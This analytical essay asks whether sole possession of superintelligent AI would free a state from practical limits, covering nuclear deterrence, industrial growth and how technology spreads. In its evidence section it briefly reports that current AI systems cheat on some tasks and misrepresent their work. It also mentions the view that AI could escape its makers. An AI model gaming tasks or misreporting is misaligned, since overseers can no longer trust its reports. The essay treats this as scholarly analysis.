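# Would superintelligent AI free a great power from every practical limit? Capability, intent and the limits of dominance

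## The claim and the terms it uses

Superintelligent AI is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but several American companies say they are trying to, and researchers on international security have begun to ask what would happen if only one state had it. One answer is that this state would dominate the others. A stronger version is that a great power in sole control of superintelligent AI could do almost anything it wished, and only its own morality would hold it back.

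Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early and much-cited version of the first answer in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over states without it. He imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers producing a century of military invention in less than ten years. He compared the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition barely matched the Iraqi army in troops, tanks and artillery, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a technological lead of twenty to thirty years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage.

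*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" on power would also overturn the nuclear balance and could decide its rivals' fate. The paper compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

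Neither text explicitly makes the claim about morality. Hendrycks and his co-authors write "may" and "could" throughout, and they expect rivals to sabotage a bid for monopoly before it succeeds. Aschenbrenner grants that nobody knows the limits of science or how much various frictions would slow progress, but he argues that a decisive military edge requires nothing "godlike". He also writes that anyone who held this power would find it hard to resist using it, and he places his hope in the wisdom of the framers of the American constitution. That restraint, whether moral or constitutional, comes from inside the winning state. A reader who accepts his picture of the outside world has little else to rely on, and taking that reasoning to its conclusion leads to the strong claim.

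Many people hold the general idea. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "dominance doctrine" and identifies it in company heads' public statements and in strategy papers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives examples from American politics, where a congressional commission has called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan doesn't specify what the winner wins, and neither does the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's remark, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, that imminent superintelligence is an existential threat to the power of everyone not developing it. His remark could be true even if the winner still faced many practical limits, since a state can lose its relative standing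 to a rival that is far from all-powerful.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Much of this writing relies on the term "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages that would enable its holder to achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). By 2026 the meaning had shifted somewhat. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the term for a state that can bring about what it wants "across all levers of power" and can go on doing so indefinitely. A state can meet this newer definition without ruling anybody, but its position has to last, which Bostrom's definition doesn't require. The newer sense is better suited to a question about limits. It describes a lead large enough for one actor to secure its preferred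 outcomes against all others and to keep that position.

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the blogger pimpale, defines a decisive strategic advantage much more narrowly, as the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Readers can easily miss a shift from this sense to Bostrom's. Showing that a state could carry out such a strike would be very important, but it would not show that the state could dominate the world in Bostrom's sense, still less that it could do so for ever.

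The advantage is relative in every sense of the term. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be quite insufficient today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from attacks that others have not yet invented.

### Three reasons for not acting

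When a state does not do something, it may be unable to do it, it may be unwilling to accept the sacrifices or risks involved, or it may object to the act itself and would refuse even without those drawbacks. The claim that only morality would limit a state with superintelligent AI means that the first two reasons would disappear and the third would remain.

In ordinary speech, "can't" covers all three. Suppose a woman in London tells her cousin in Sydney that she can't come to his wedding. If the wedding starts in an hour, she means it literally, because no aircraft is fast enough. If it is next month, she probably means that the fare would use up her savings. Yet she might spend the same savings on the same fare for her brother's funeral without much thought, because she wants more strongly to be there. Now suppose she could get the ticket by using a friend's credit card with no chance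 of discovery. She refuses because she is unwilling to steal, however easy it would be.

Let p be the chance of success if an actor tries, V what success is worth to the actor, and C the cost it expects to bear. An act is impossible when p stays near zero however much the actor spends. It is too costly when pV is smaller than C. A moral constraint is a refusal that holds even when p is 1 and C is 0. Impossibility and excessive cost are both practical constraints, meaning that something outside the actor's values stands in the way. But excessive cost, unlike impossibility, also depends on the actor's values, because V is how much the actor values success and C depends partly on how much it minds a loss.

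For a military example, suppose a state is considering a disarming first strike, an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. Its planners expect two enemy warheads to survive and reach its cities. With the same missiles and sensors, a government that could not bear to lose a single city would rule out the strike, but one willing to lose two cities to end its rival would have a usable option. Patell and Guest write that a decisive advantage requires the expected harm from retaliation to fall below "unacceptably disastrous levels". The word "unacceptably" makes this condition depend on the attacker's values, although it looks purely technical.

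The target's values matter as well. Commenters on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argued over whether the United States could have dominated the world with its first few atom bombs. One thought that a superweapon "used without moral constraint" might have had that effect. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that Stalin had never cared about casualties. On this view, the bombs would have given the United States less control than their destructive power suggests, because the Soviet Union would not have yielded. A third commenter thought that the United States would probably have declined even odds of hegemony and destruction, whereas an agent without aversion to risk might have accepted them.

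Patell and Guest build the same dependence into a formal model. A state that has gained a decisive advantage chooses whether to exploit it against a rival. If it does, its payoff is θV<sub>D</sub> − m, where V<sub>D</sub> is the gain from dominance, m is the penalty for breaking an earlier promise of restraint, and θ is 1 for an aggressive state and 0 for a restrained one. If it does not, its payoff is 0. If V<sub>D</sub> is 10 and m is 4, the aggressive state gains 6 by exploiting its advantage and does so, while the restrained state would lose 4 and holds back, even though their AI is equally good and they face the same penalty. If m falls to 0, the restrained state gets nothing either way and is indifferent. It has no appetite for dominance, but it isn't morally constrained, because a morally constrained state would count exploitation as a loss even without a penalty.

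The strong claim is that superintelligence would leave a great power limited only by its own values. To have content, this must mean that no outside fact or party could inflict a loss that an ordinarily self-interested government would mind, which is a very demanding claim about the world. A defender might instead say that a state which holds back for fear of losing a city is limited only by its own values, because the loss matters only if the state values the city. But in that sense every state today, including weak ones, is limited only by its own values, and superintelligence makes no difference.

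Capability, then, is what an actor could achieve if it tried, relative to a stated aim and a stated level of losses. The Gulf War figures show why both have to be stated. The coalition could destroy an Iraqi army in the field while losing a few hundred lives, but the figures don't show what losses governing Iraq would have involved. That was not the coalition's aim, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The newer definition of decisive strategic advantage also depends on the actor's aim, because it refers to preferred outcomes. A state that prefers to be left alone can meet it with far less power than one that wants to run the world.

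### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place the argument for the strong claim looks like this:

1. One state gains superintelligent AI that it controls, with a long enough lead over its rivals.
2. The AI removes the material and logistical limits on what the state can do.
3. Rivals can no longer retaliate.
4. Military superiority yields political control.
5. The state no longer depends on people who could refuse.

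Therefore only the state's own values limit it.

The first premise contains two conditions, control and lead. Amadori and colleagues point out that confidence in control divides the dominance doctrine from the view that superintelligent AI would escape its makers and destroy or disempower humanity. If the AI does not obey the state, what the state could do with it hardly matters. Aschenbrenner thinks of the lead in years, but allows that months might be enough if AI systems rapidly improved their successors, a process known as an intelligence explosion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure that being first is what counts. They imagine AI capability as a series of numbered levels and suggest that no single level need be decisive. A state at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but be unable to overwhelm one at level 29. A rival that close might also catch up by stealing the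 leader's model.

Aschenbrenner supports the second premise by describing robot factories that multiply rapidly, economic growth in the tens of percent a year, and weapons by the million. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that a leading country could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance by buying or otherwise securing critical minerals and the best sites for power generation before others saw their importance. The definition of superintelligence does not directly support the premise, because it covers only cognitive tasks. A country whose AI designs factories better than humans do would still have to build them, and the premise assumes that it could.

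The third premise concerns second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack. Aschenbrenner thinks it likely that superintelligence could remove this capability, with better sensors finding submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones sabotaging warheads, and factories turning out thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Hendrycks and colleagues list similar possibilities, including a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), in AI Frontiers, argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture, so that a country with a lead could build what a disarming strike requires faster than its rivals could build countermeasures.

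Political control gets much less argument than weapons do. The case for it rests partly on a comparison with the Conquistadors. In the 2014 reading group, one commenter offered them as a model of decisive strategic advantage, citing a few hundred men defeating empires of millions. Others answered that imported disease had helped the Spaniards and that large numbers of local rebels had joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, replied some years afterwards that an AI bent on conquest would find local allies too. It might, but a conqueror who depends on allies has to keep them, which is a practical constraint.

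The last premise concerns the state's own people. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may disobey. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this would no longer be true if AI loyal to a dictator could perform the key functions of the state. Aschenbrenner imagines a robotic army and police force that a single leader programs for perfect obedience, which would end the risk of coups and popular rebellions. Without this premise, the conclusion fails even for a state with no foreign enemies left, because its own officers could still refuse orders, which would constrain the leaders whatever their morals.

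The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that its five premises cover every practical constraint. If they omit one, all five could be true and the conclusion false. No technology can change the laws of physics, so the second premise cannot be true without qualification. This is presumably why careful versions of the claim include the words "almost anything".

### Strong and weak forms

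The strong claim is that no practical limits would remain. It requires all five premises, so it is at most as probable as the least probable of them. People who find the strong claim convincing often have a weaker one in mind.

One such claim is that the state could defeat any single rival in war. This depends on the lead and on enough new technology and industrial output to win, which is much less than removing all material limits. Against a rival with nuclear weapons, it also depends on the premise about retaliation. It does not depend on the premise about political control, because a state can destroy an army and then withdraw. It also does not require replacing people with obedient machines, since armies of ordinary soldiers have won wars. The Gulf War is decent evidence that a large technological lead can defeat an opponent without nuclear weapons. Subnuclear dominance is more modest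 still, because by definition it leaves rivals' nuclear deterrents intact.

Another weak claim is that the state could block any rival's attempt to build superintelligent AI. Amadori and colleagues describe a leader using a decisive advantage to stop all other AI programmes, by threats or military action, and so make its position permanent. The leader would need its head start, the means to find and disable particular facilities, and some reason to think that the victim will not answer with nuclear weapons. Even with its arsenal untouched, the victim could hold back if it preferred losing an AI project to starting a nuclear war. A government that expected to lose its independence along with the project might not have that preference. If the blocking claim is true, the first premise also becomes easier to satisfy, because a leader that can stop its pursuers keeps its lead for as long as it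 goes on stopping them.

Even a weaker claim about a state's power can be frightening. A state that could ruin any other country but govern none of them would be a grave danger to its neighbours, but it would still be far from free of practical limits.

The opposing view is that no dominant power has ever had total control, and that a state with superintelligent AI would still be limited by nuclear retaliation, physics, politics and other people's resistance. People who hold this view can still accept that such a state would be very powerful. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who write on AI and nuclear strategy, told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence does much to stop even a state far ahead in technology from imposing its political will on weaker adversaries. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite as a sceptic, argues that countermeasures could thwart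 attempts to neutralise a deterrent and that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome them. Patell and Guest think it "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage will be possible, but add that foreign governments may still fear one.

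## Physical and logistical limits on a state with superintelligent AI

Superintelligence is only an ability to think, so anyone who claims it would remove a state's material limits has to explain how better thinking would produce more physical goods. The usual explanation is that AI would automate research and then design, robots would build factories and more robots, and the state would plan supply and transport better. The speed of this process also determines how much a lead over rivals is worth, so it makes sense to test the premises about material limits and the lead together.

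### From research to factories

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the population of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by less than 5%. They get this figure by estimating that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year and that the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Once AI did as much research as people do, total research effort would grow at close to the 25-fold rate. Technology would speed up by less than that, because ideas get harder to find as a field matures and researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Allowing for both effects, they calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of technological progress in that time. In their conservative scenario, AI research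 effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade.

Research also needs laboratory equipment, physical experiments and waiting. To allow for these, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which their scenario still easily exceeds, and they think a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not. But the allowance is a guess, and if progress in some field is limited by experiments that must be done one after another, extra thinking may not make up for the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply in part that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computing could supply a century's worth of advances even if medicine made no progress. That is a reasonable claim about technology in general, but it is less help to a state that needs one particular sensor or alloy.

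A lead could widen fastest in AI research itself, where each improved system can help to build the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the mathematics. Let A be the efficiency with which AI systems turn computing power into research, and H the amount of computing power, so that HA is the amount of AI research labour. A common economic model then gives

dA/dt = δ(HA)<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup> = δH<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

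Here δ is the productivity of each researcher, λ is at most 1 and falls as researchers duplicate more of each other's work, and β is higher the faster ideas get harder to find. With H fixed, the outcome depends on whether λ exceeds β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the exponent on A is 1.3, and in the model progress accelerates until A becomes infinite on a definite date. If λ stays at 0.8 and β is 1, the exponent is 0.8 and A grows more slowly than an exponential.

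Ord doesn't expect anything to become infinite. He mainly argues that economists have neglected the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. Suppose every round takes three months. After two years there have been eight rounds, and however large the gain in each, A is still finite. Infinitely many rounds could fit into half a year only if their length kept shrinking towards zero, for example from three months to six weeks to three weeks and so on. Ord concludes that a period of explosive progress would probably end when the generation time could fall no further. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a training run can currently take three months or more. Developers can shorten the round by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how far that can go.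 Even so, Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap in capability between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

Automated design would draw on the same supply of AI labour. An AI system could generate a vast number of designs for an engine or a factory, test them in simulation and send only the best to a workshop. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, work that MacAskill and Moorhouse think would in some ways have taken laboratories millions of researcher-years. But a simulation is only as good as the knowledge behind it, and where that knowledge is incomplete, engineers still have to build and test a prototype.

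The boldest claims concern robots. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. Binder argues that AGI could also operate machinery, since industrial arms have been strong and precise for half a century and have lacked only competent control. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. More importantly for growth, factories could make more robots. Today there is little point in building a factory without workers to staff it, and Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. An economy that manufactured its own workers could reinvest far more.

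To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In a simple case with one product, if a hundred machines can replace their own worn-out parts, make the materials they use up, and still produce another hundred machines in a year, their number doubles every year. With hundreds of products, Binder has to find the mix of industries that lets everything expand together. Assuming no new inventions, he finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 American production methods could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays.

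That rate applies to a sector that already runs on robots. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double its overall production. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. On these figures, a state that obtained AGI would have plans for an automated industry and some of its first factories within about a year.

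Better planning could bring gains sooner. In 1945 Wassily Leontief used input-output analysis, which he had developed, to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, and military planners then used it to study how fast industry could remobilise. AI could make such projections continuously and in far more detail, and it could direct human workers until robots were ready. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill treat AI-directed human labour as the first phase of an industrial explosion. Good planning cuts the time that lorries, ships and machines spend idle, but a cargo ship at 20 knots still takes about eleven days to cross 5,400 nautical miles of the Pacific.

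### The arithmetic of a lead

If the leader's output doubles every T months and a rival follows the same path L months behind, then after t months the leader's output has multiplied by 2<sup>t/T</sup> and the rival's by 2<sup>(t−L)/T</sup>. The leader's output is therefore 2<sup>L/T</sup> times the rival's. This ratio does not depend on t, so it stays the same for as long as both keep growing this way, and its size depends only on how many doublings fit into the lead.

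| Lead | Output doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.26 | 1.59 | 2.52 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 24 months | 4 | 16 | 256 |

If output doubles every year, a four-month lead gives the leader 26% more output than its rival, and a two-year lead gives it four times as much, the figure Binder uses for military production. Even with four times its rival's production, a state still has to choose what to build and wait for it to be built. A two-year lead would give a ratio of 256 only if output doubled every three months, which is far faster than Binder's estimate from existing methods. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson finds it plausible that physical infrastructure could eventually double in weeks, but he is describing the limit of technology, and a state would have to go through many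 slower doublings first.

The formula leaves out the starting sizes of the two economies. If the rival starts with twice the leader's industrial capacity and output doubles every year, a one-year lead only brings the leader level with the rival.

It also gives both countries the same growth rate, which they might not choose. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, compared with every 12 if it reinvested everything. Suppose the leader reinvests half to keep its citizens comfortable, while a rival two years behind reinvests everything. Both would have grown eightfold five years after the leader began, and the rival would be ahead from then on.

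Differences in construction time could have a similar effect. The research group Epoch AI reports that new factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China, and sometimes only 6 to 9, but two years or more in most Western countries. If a Western state were a year ahead in AI but needed 24 months to build the factories its AI had designed, and China needed 12, their first new factories would open at the same time. Davidson and MacAskill discuss on their podcast whether an authoritarian state could reach AGI second and still achieve industrial dominance first. On these figures it could, though a Western government that took this seriously would presumably try to build faster.

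The formula might also understate a lead. Growth could speed up as an economy got larger, in which case the larger economy would pull further and further ahead. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub>/(1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t), where Y is output and Y<sub>0</sub> is output at the start. If k is 0.01, t is in years and the starting outputs are 2 and 1, the larger economy is twice the size of the smaller at first, three times after 25 years, six times after 40 and 51 times after 49. If growth followed this path, a country with a moderate lead could eventually produce nearly all the world's output.

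The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a country, or a bloc of allies, would need more than half of world output before it could leave the others behind. He thinks the United States might get there through its lead in AI, and notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold while everyone else's stayed the same, the American share would rise from 25% to a little over 70%.

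No country makes everything it needs, so the leader would also have to manage without some of its suppliers, or at least be able to threaten to. To make advanced chips alone, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, and thinks a country might accept such a loss if growth were fast enough to make it up soon. He doesn't consider whether other countries would go to war to stop the leader pulling away. He tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others copying its technology.

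### Limits that thinking does not remove

Some physical limits make an action impossible, while others only delay it. The difference matters less for a state that relies on a temporary lead, because it has a deadline. If its lead will last 18 months and an obstacle takes three years to clear, the state cannot carry out any plan that depends on clearing that obstacle before the lead ends.

A few prohibitions are absolute. No machine can put out more energy than it takes in, and no signal can travel faster than light.

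Energy is a softer limit. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, but coal and gas could last much longer if governments ignored the effect on the climate. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would, at today's costs, lengthen the economy's doubling time from about one year to nearly two. Sunlight brings roughly 170,000 terawatts to the Earth, about 8,500 times the roughly 20 terawatts people now use. If energy use doubled every year, it would match that amount in about 13 years. That is far more energy than a state would need to fight a war, and a state able to collect energy in space could go further, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Over a few years, energy delays what a state can do and limits how much it can do at once.

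Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so even a steep rise in the cost of minerals would hardly slow growth. He also thinks the Earth has enough minerals for an economy much larger than today's. But a weapons programme may need a particular material that comes from one refinery, perhaps in a rival's territory, and a new refinery takes time to build. Chan and colleagues list the need to create supply chains for specialised materials among the reasons why even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technological progress. A shortage of this kind usually delays a programme, but blocks it if there is no substitute and the state cannot buy, seize or make the material before its lead runs out.

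Construction takes time even when nobody makes a mistake, because foundations come before walls and a machine tool has to exist before it can cut the parts of the next one. Past emergencies give some idea of how much urgency can speed this up. According to Epoch AI, demand shocks such as mobilisation in the Second World War and drone production after the war in Ukraine raised the growth rate of production by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Similar shocks would make the output of four-legged robots double every 5 to 8 months and the output of more mature types double every 10 to 16. Epoch AI isn't sure whether these precedents are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robotics. AI might manage such an expansion better than people did, but the governments behind the earlier ones were already trying very hard.

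Such delays can also leave a state more exposed. AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine against it, as Chan and colleagues point out, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to patients one by one. A government with superintelligent AI might therefore know how to protect its population months before it could finish doing so.

Some experiments have to run in real time. If a drug has an effect that appears only after five years, it takes five years to observe. Old data and simulations could make many trials unnecessary, and AI could choose the remaining trials better and run thousands at once, but their results would still take five years. A government could act on an untested design instead of waiting, but it would be less likely to succeed. Weapons are harder to test, because the most informative test is against an enemy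 who is trying to defeat them, and that can't happen until the war has begun.

Some limits on prediction do not go away with time. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially. An error that starts at e and doubles every d days reaches an intolerable size E after d·log<sub>2</sub>(E/e) days. If errors double every two days, making the measurements a thousand times more accurate adds about ten doublings before the error reaches E, which extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster. No realistic improvement in sensors or computing would therefore yield a precise forecast for a particular day a year ahead.

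Even when chaos makes forecasting impossible, a state can still act effectively, just as a sailor who can't predict next month's wind can cross the ocean by adjusting the sails when it changes. A state with superintelligent AI could adjust its plans often and quickly, and could prepare for many outcomes at once. It would have most trouble with a single irreversible step whose success depended on details it could not foresee. It is unclear whether wars and politics are chaotic in the mathematical sense, but small accidents matter in both, so a planner would be unwise to assume they are not chaotic.

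### How fast new technology spreads

Even a technology that works takes time to change what armies can do. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) compares AI with electricity, which economists call a general-purpose technology because it keeps improving, has many uses and changes the technologies around it. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came after they rebuilt their plants to give each machine its own motor. Armed forces likewise adopted electricity piece by piece, in wireless telegraphs, searchlights, submarines and the aiming of guns. The dynamo dates from 1871, but military uses of electricity were still growing in breadth and depth between the world wars.

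A military gained much less from having one good electrical device early than from having the engineers, factories and power stations to use electricity everywhere. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to exploit electrification as fully as Britain did. Ding and Dafoe calculate that Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per head until 1930.

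Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on a later version of Ding and Dafoe's work to argue that, if AI follows this pattern, a state with the best models could not turn them into military dominance within a year or two. They add that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics casts doubt on whether AI could produce them quickly enough. Rendall and colleagues report a related objection from sceptics, that even the most brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production, and people have to fit them into practice.

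Ding and Dafoe argue that the slow adoption of general-purpose technologies favours armed forces backed by a strong civilian industry. They reject the common view that these technologies soon let laggards catch up. If the state with the best AI also had the strongest industry, its military advantage might arrive late but last a long time. If another country had the strongest industry, it might gain more from AI than the inventor did.

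Binder replies that AI could spread much faster than electricity because taking on AGI workers would be more like the arrival of skilled labourers than the spread of cars or trains. People have already adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. Binder's argument seems right about skills. Ding and Dafoe emphasise the role of engineering education in spreading a general-purpose technology, and a company can copy a trained AI system in far less time than it takes to train an engineer. The argument is less convincing about buildings and machines. Electrified factories needed new layouts as well as people who understood electricity, and a company with an AI engineer that knew the best layout would still need to build it.

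Binder accepts that adoption may take a few years but calls this a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for predicting when an industrial explosion will happen, but a few years can decide which country is ahead. Suppose a leader obtains AGI two years before its rival and needs three years to adopt it across its economy. If the rival also needs three years, it stays two years behind. But a rival with newer factories, or one that can learn from the leader's mistakes, might need only one year, and then both would finish at the same time.

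Rivals can learn a good deal from a leader's technology. In the 20th century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States partly by adopting technologies developed elsewhere. More recently, according to Forethought's analysis, the makers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American companies' training techniques. OpenAI had helped its competitors just by announcing its o1 model with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of an AI they pay to use, and take apart robots they buy to learn how they work.

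Ordinary commerce might spread the technology further. Davidson pictures American AI telling workers in Germany how to make better robots with German factories and machines. American companies would compete for this business because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. Most of the new robots, and the robots they built, would then be outside it too. Washington could forbid the sales, but American companies would lose a great deal of revenue and might lose their customers to Chinese competitors.

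Rivals could also steal the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level cybersecurity scale on which a company at the top level could withstand a determined effort by a well-equipped state. They write that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three and could not reach four or five within a few months. They also report an argument that adding data and computing power brings diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up with it. A government could reduce the risk of theft by having AI systems do the research in guarded data centres, which would leave fewer people to bribe or recruit. It would have to set this up before it lost its lead, and the factories it built afterwards would be harder to hide.

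### The evidence in late 2026

AI is already doing much of the work of AI research. In a September 2026 survey of the evidence, Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. The best systems can complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, compared with seconds in 2023. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate from such trends that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

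These figures, some of which a company compiled about itself, measure how much AI does, not how much faster research goes. If writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI reduces this to nothing, the researcher works at most 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60% remains. Current systems also cheat on some tasks, misrepresent their work and need people to step in. GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level at which an intelligence explosion would begin, although newer systems are probably getting close.

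Progress after full automation would depend on r, the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, the growth of the AI workforce outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress accelerates. Central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

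Chan and colleagues stress that the data behind these estimates are limited, and several things could slow progress. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and it is unclear whether their experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. After 2028, the supply of internet text is on course to be too small to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers quickly, but answers in fields such as biology may need laboratory tests. This suggests that a leading state's advantage would probably appear first in largely digital activities. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as their example of where a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

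Some AI experts think advanced AI could rapidly accelerate progress in other technologies. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of those who answered thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would be more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. But they were predicting the effects of something nobody has observed, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of how long it takes to build industrial plants such as refineries.

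The evidence on AI research shows how fast the leading companies are moving, but not which state is ahead or by how much. Public test scores are a poor guide to the gap between American and Chinese models. Many comparisons set the best closed models, which their makers keep on their own computers, against the best open models, which anyone can download. Chinese companies make many of the leading open models, so readers can easily mistake the difference for a gap between the two countries. But American companies also release open models and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed, so the difference partly reflects companies' decisions about which models to make open. Even comparing each country's best released models could mislead, because companies use new systems internally first and, as Chan and colleagues warn, could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing.

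Even an accurate figure for the gap between two countries' models would not settle how far ahead one state was. A country six months behind in AI could be a year ahead in building factories, or could steal the leading model next week. It could also start trying harder. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, so its current lag behind the United States may be a poor guide to how closely it could follow if it were.

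## Nuclear retaliation as a limit

A state with far better AI and far more factories than its rivals would still have to consider what they could do in return. The argument's third premise is that these rivals could no longer retaliate. Aschenbrenner, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, expects the advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". If he is wrong, the state could outproduce a nuclear-armed rival many times over and still have a practical reason to leave that rival's most important interests alone.

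### How retaliation limits a stronger state

A country has a secure second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive any attack to do unacceptable damage in return. The United States divides its weapons among missiles in hardened silos, submarines and bombers, so an attacker would have to defeat all three at once. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. American politicians have thought their own public would not accept this arrangement. A small force that an enemy can't find may deter attack better than a large one whose location is known.

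Winter-Levy explained the effect to 80,000 Hours with an idea from the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis. Once two states can each retaliate, the outcome of a dispute depends less on which has the stronger economy or army than on which cares more about the issue and will run a higher risk of nuclear war. He compared the United States with Russia, whose economy is about one fifteenth the size and whose conventional forces are far weaker. Washington still has limited leverage over Moscow on matters that Russia's leaders care about deeply, because they can respond with steps that make nuclear escalation, or a nuclear accident, more likely.

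Such a threat can work even though a nuclear war would destroy Russia too, because its leaders can threaten to raise the risk of war rather than to start one. Suppose a concession is worth 10 to the United States and losing several cities would be a loss of 10,000. A 1% chance of losing them is then an expected loss of 100, ten times the value of the concession. Raising the risk also endangers Russia, so its leaders would do it only over something they valued very highly, such as their territory or the survival of their government. Nobody would believe the threat on smaller matters, so the stronger state could still demand a lot and may get it.

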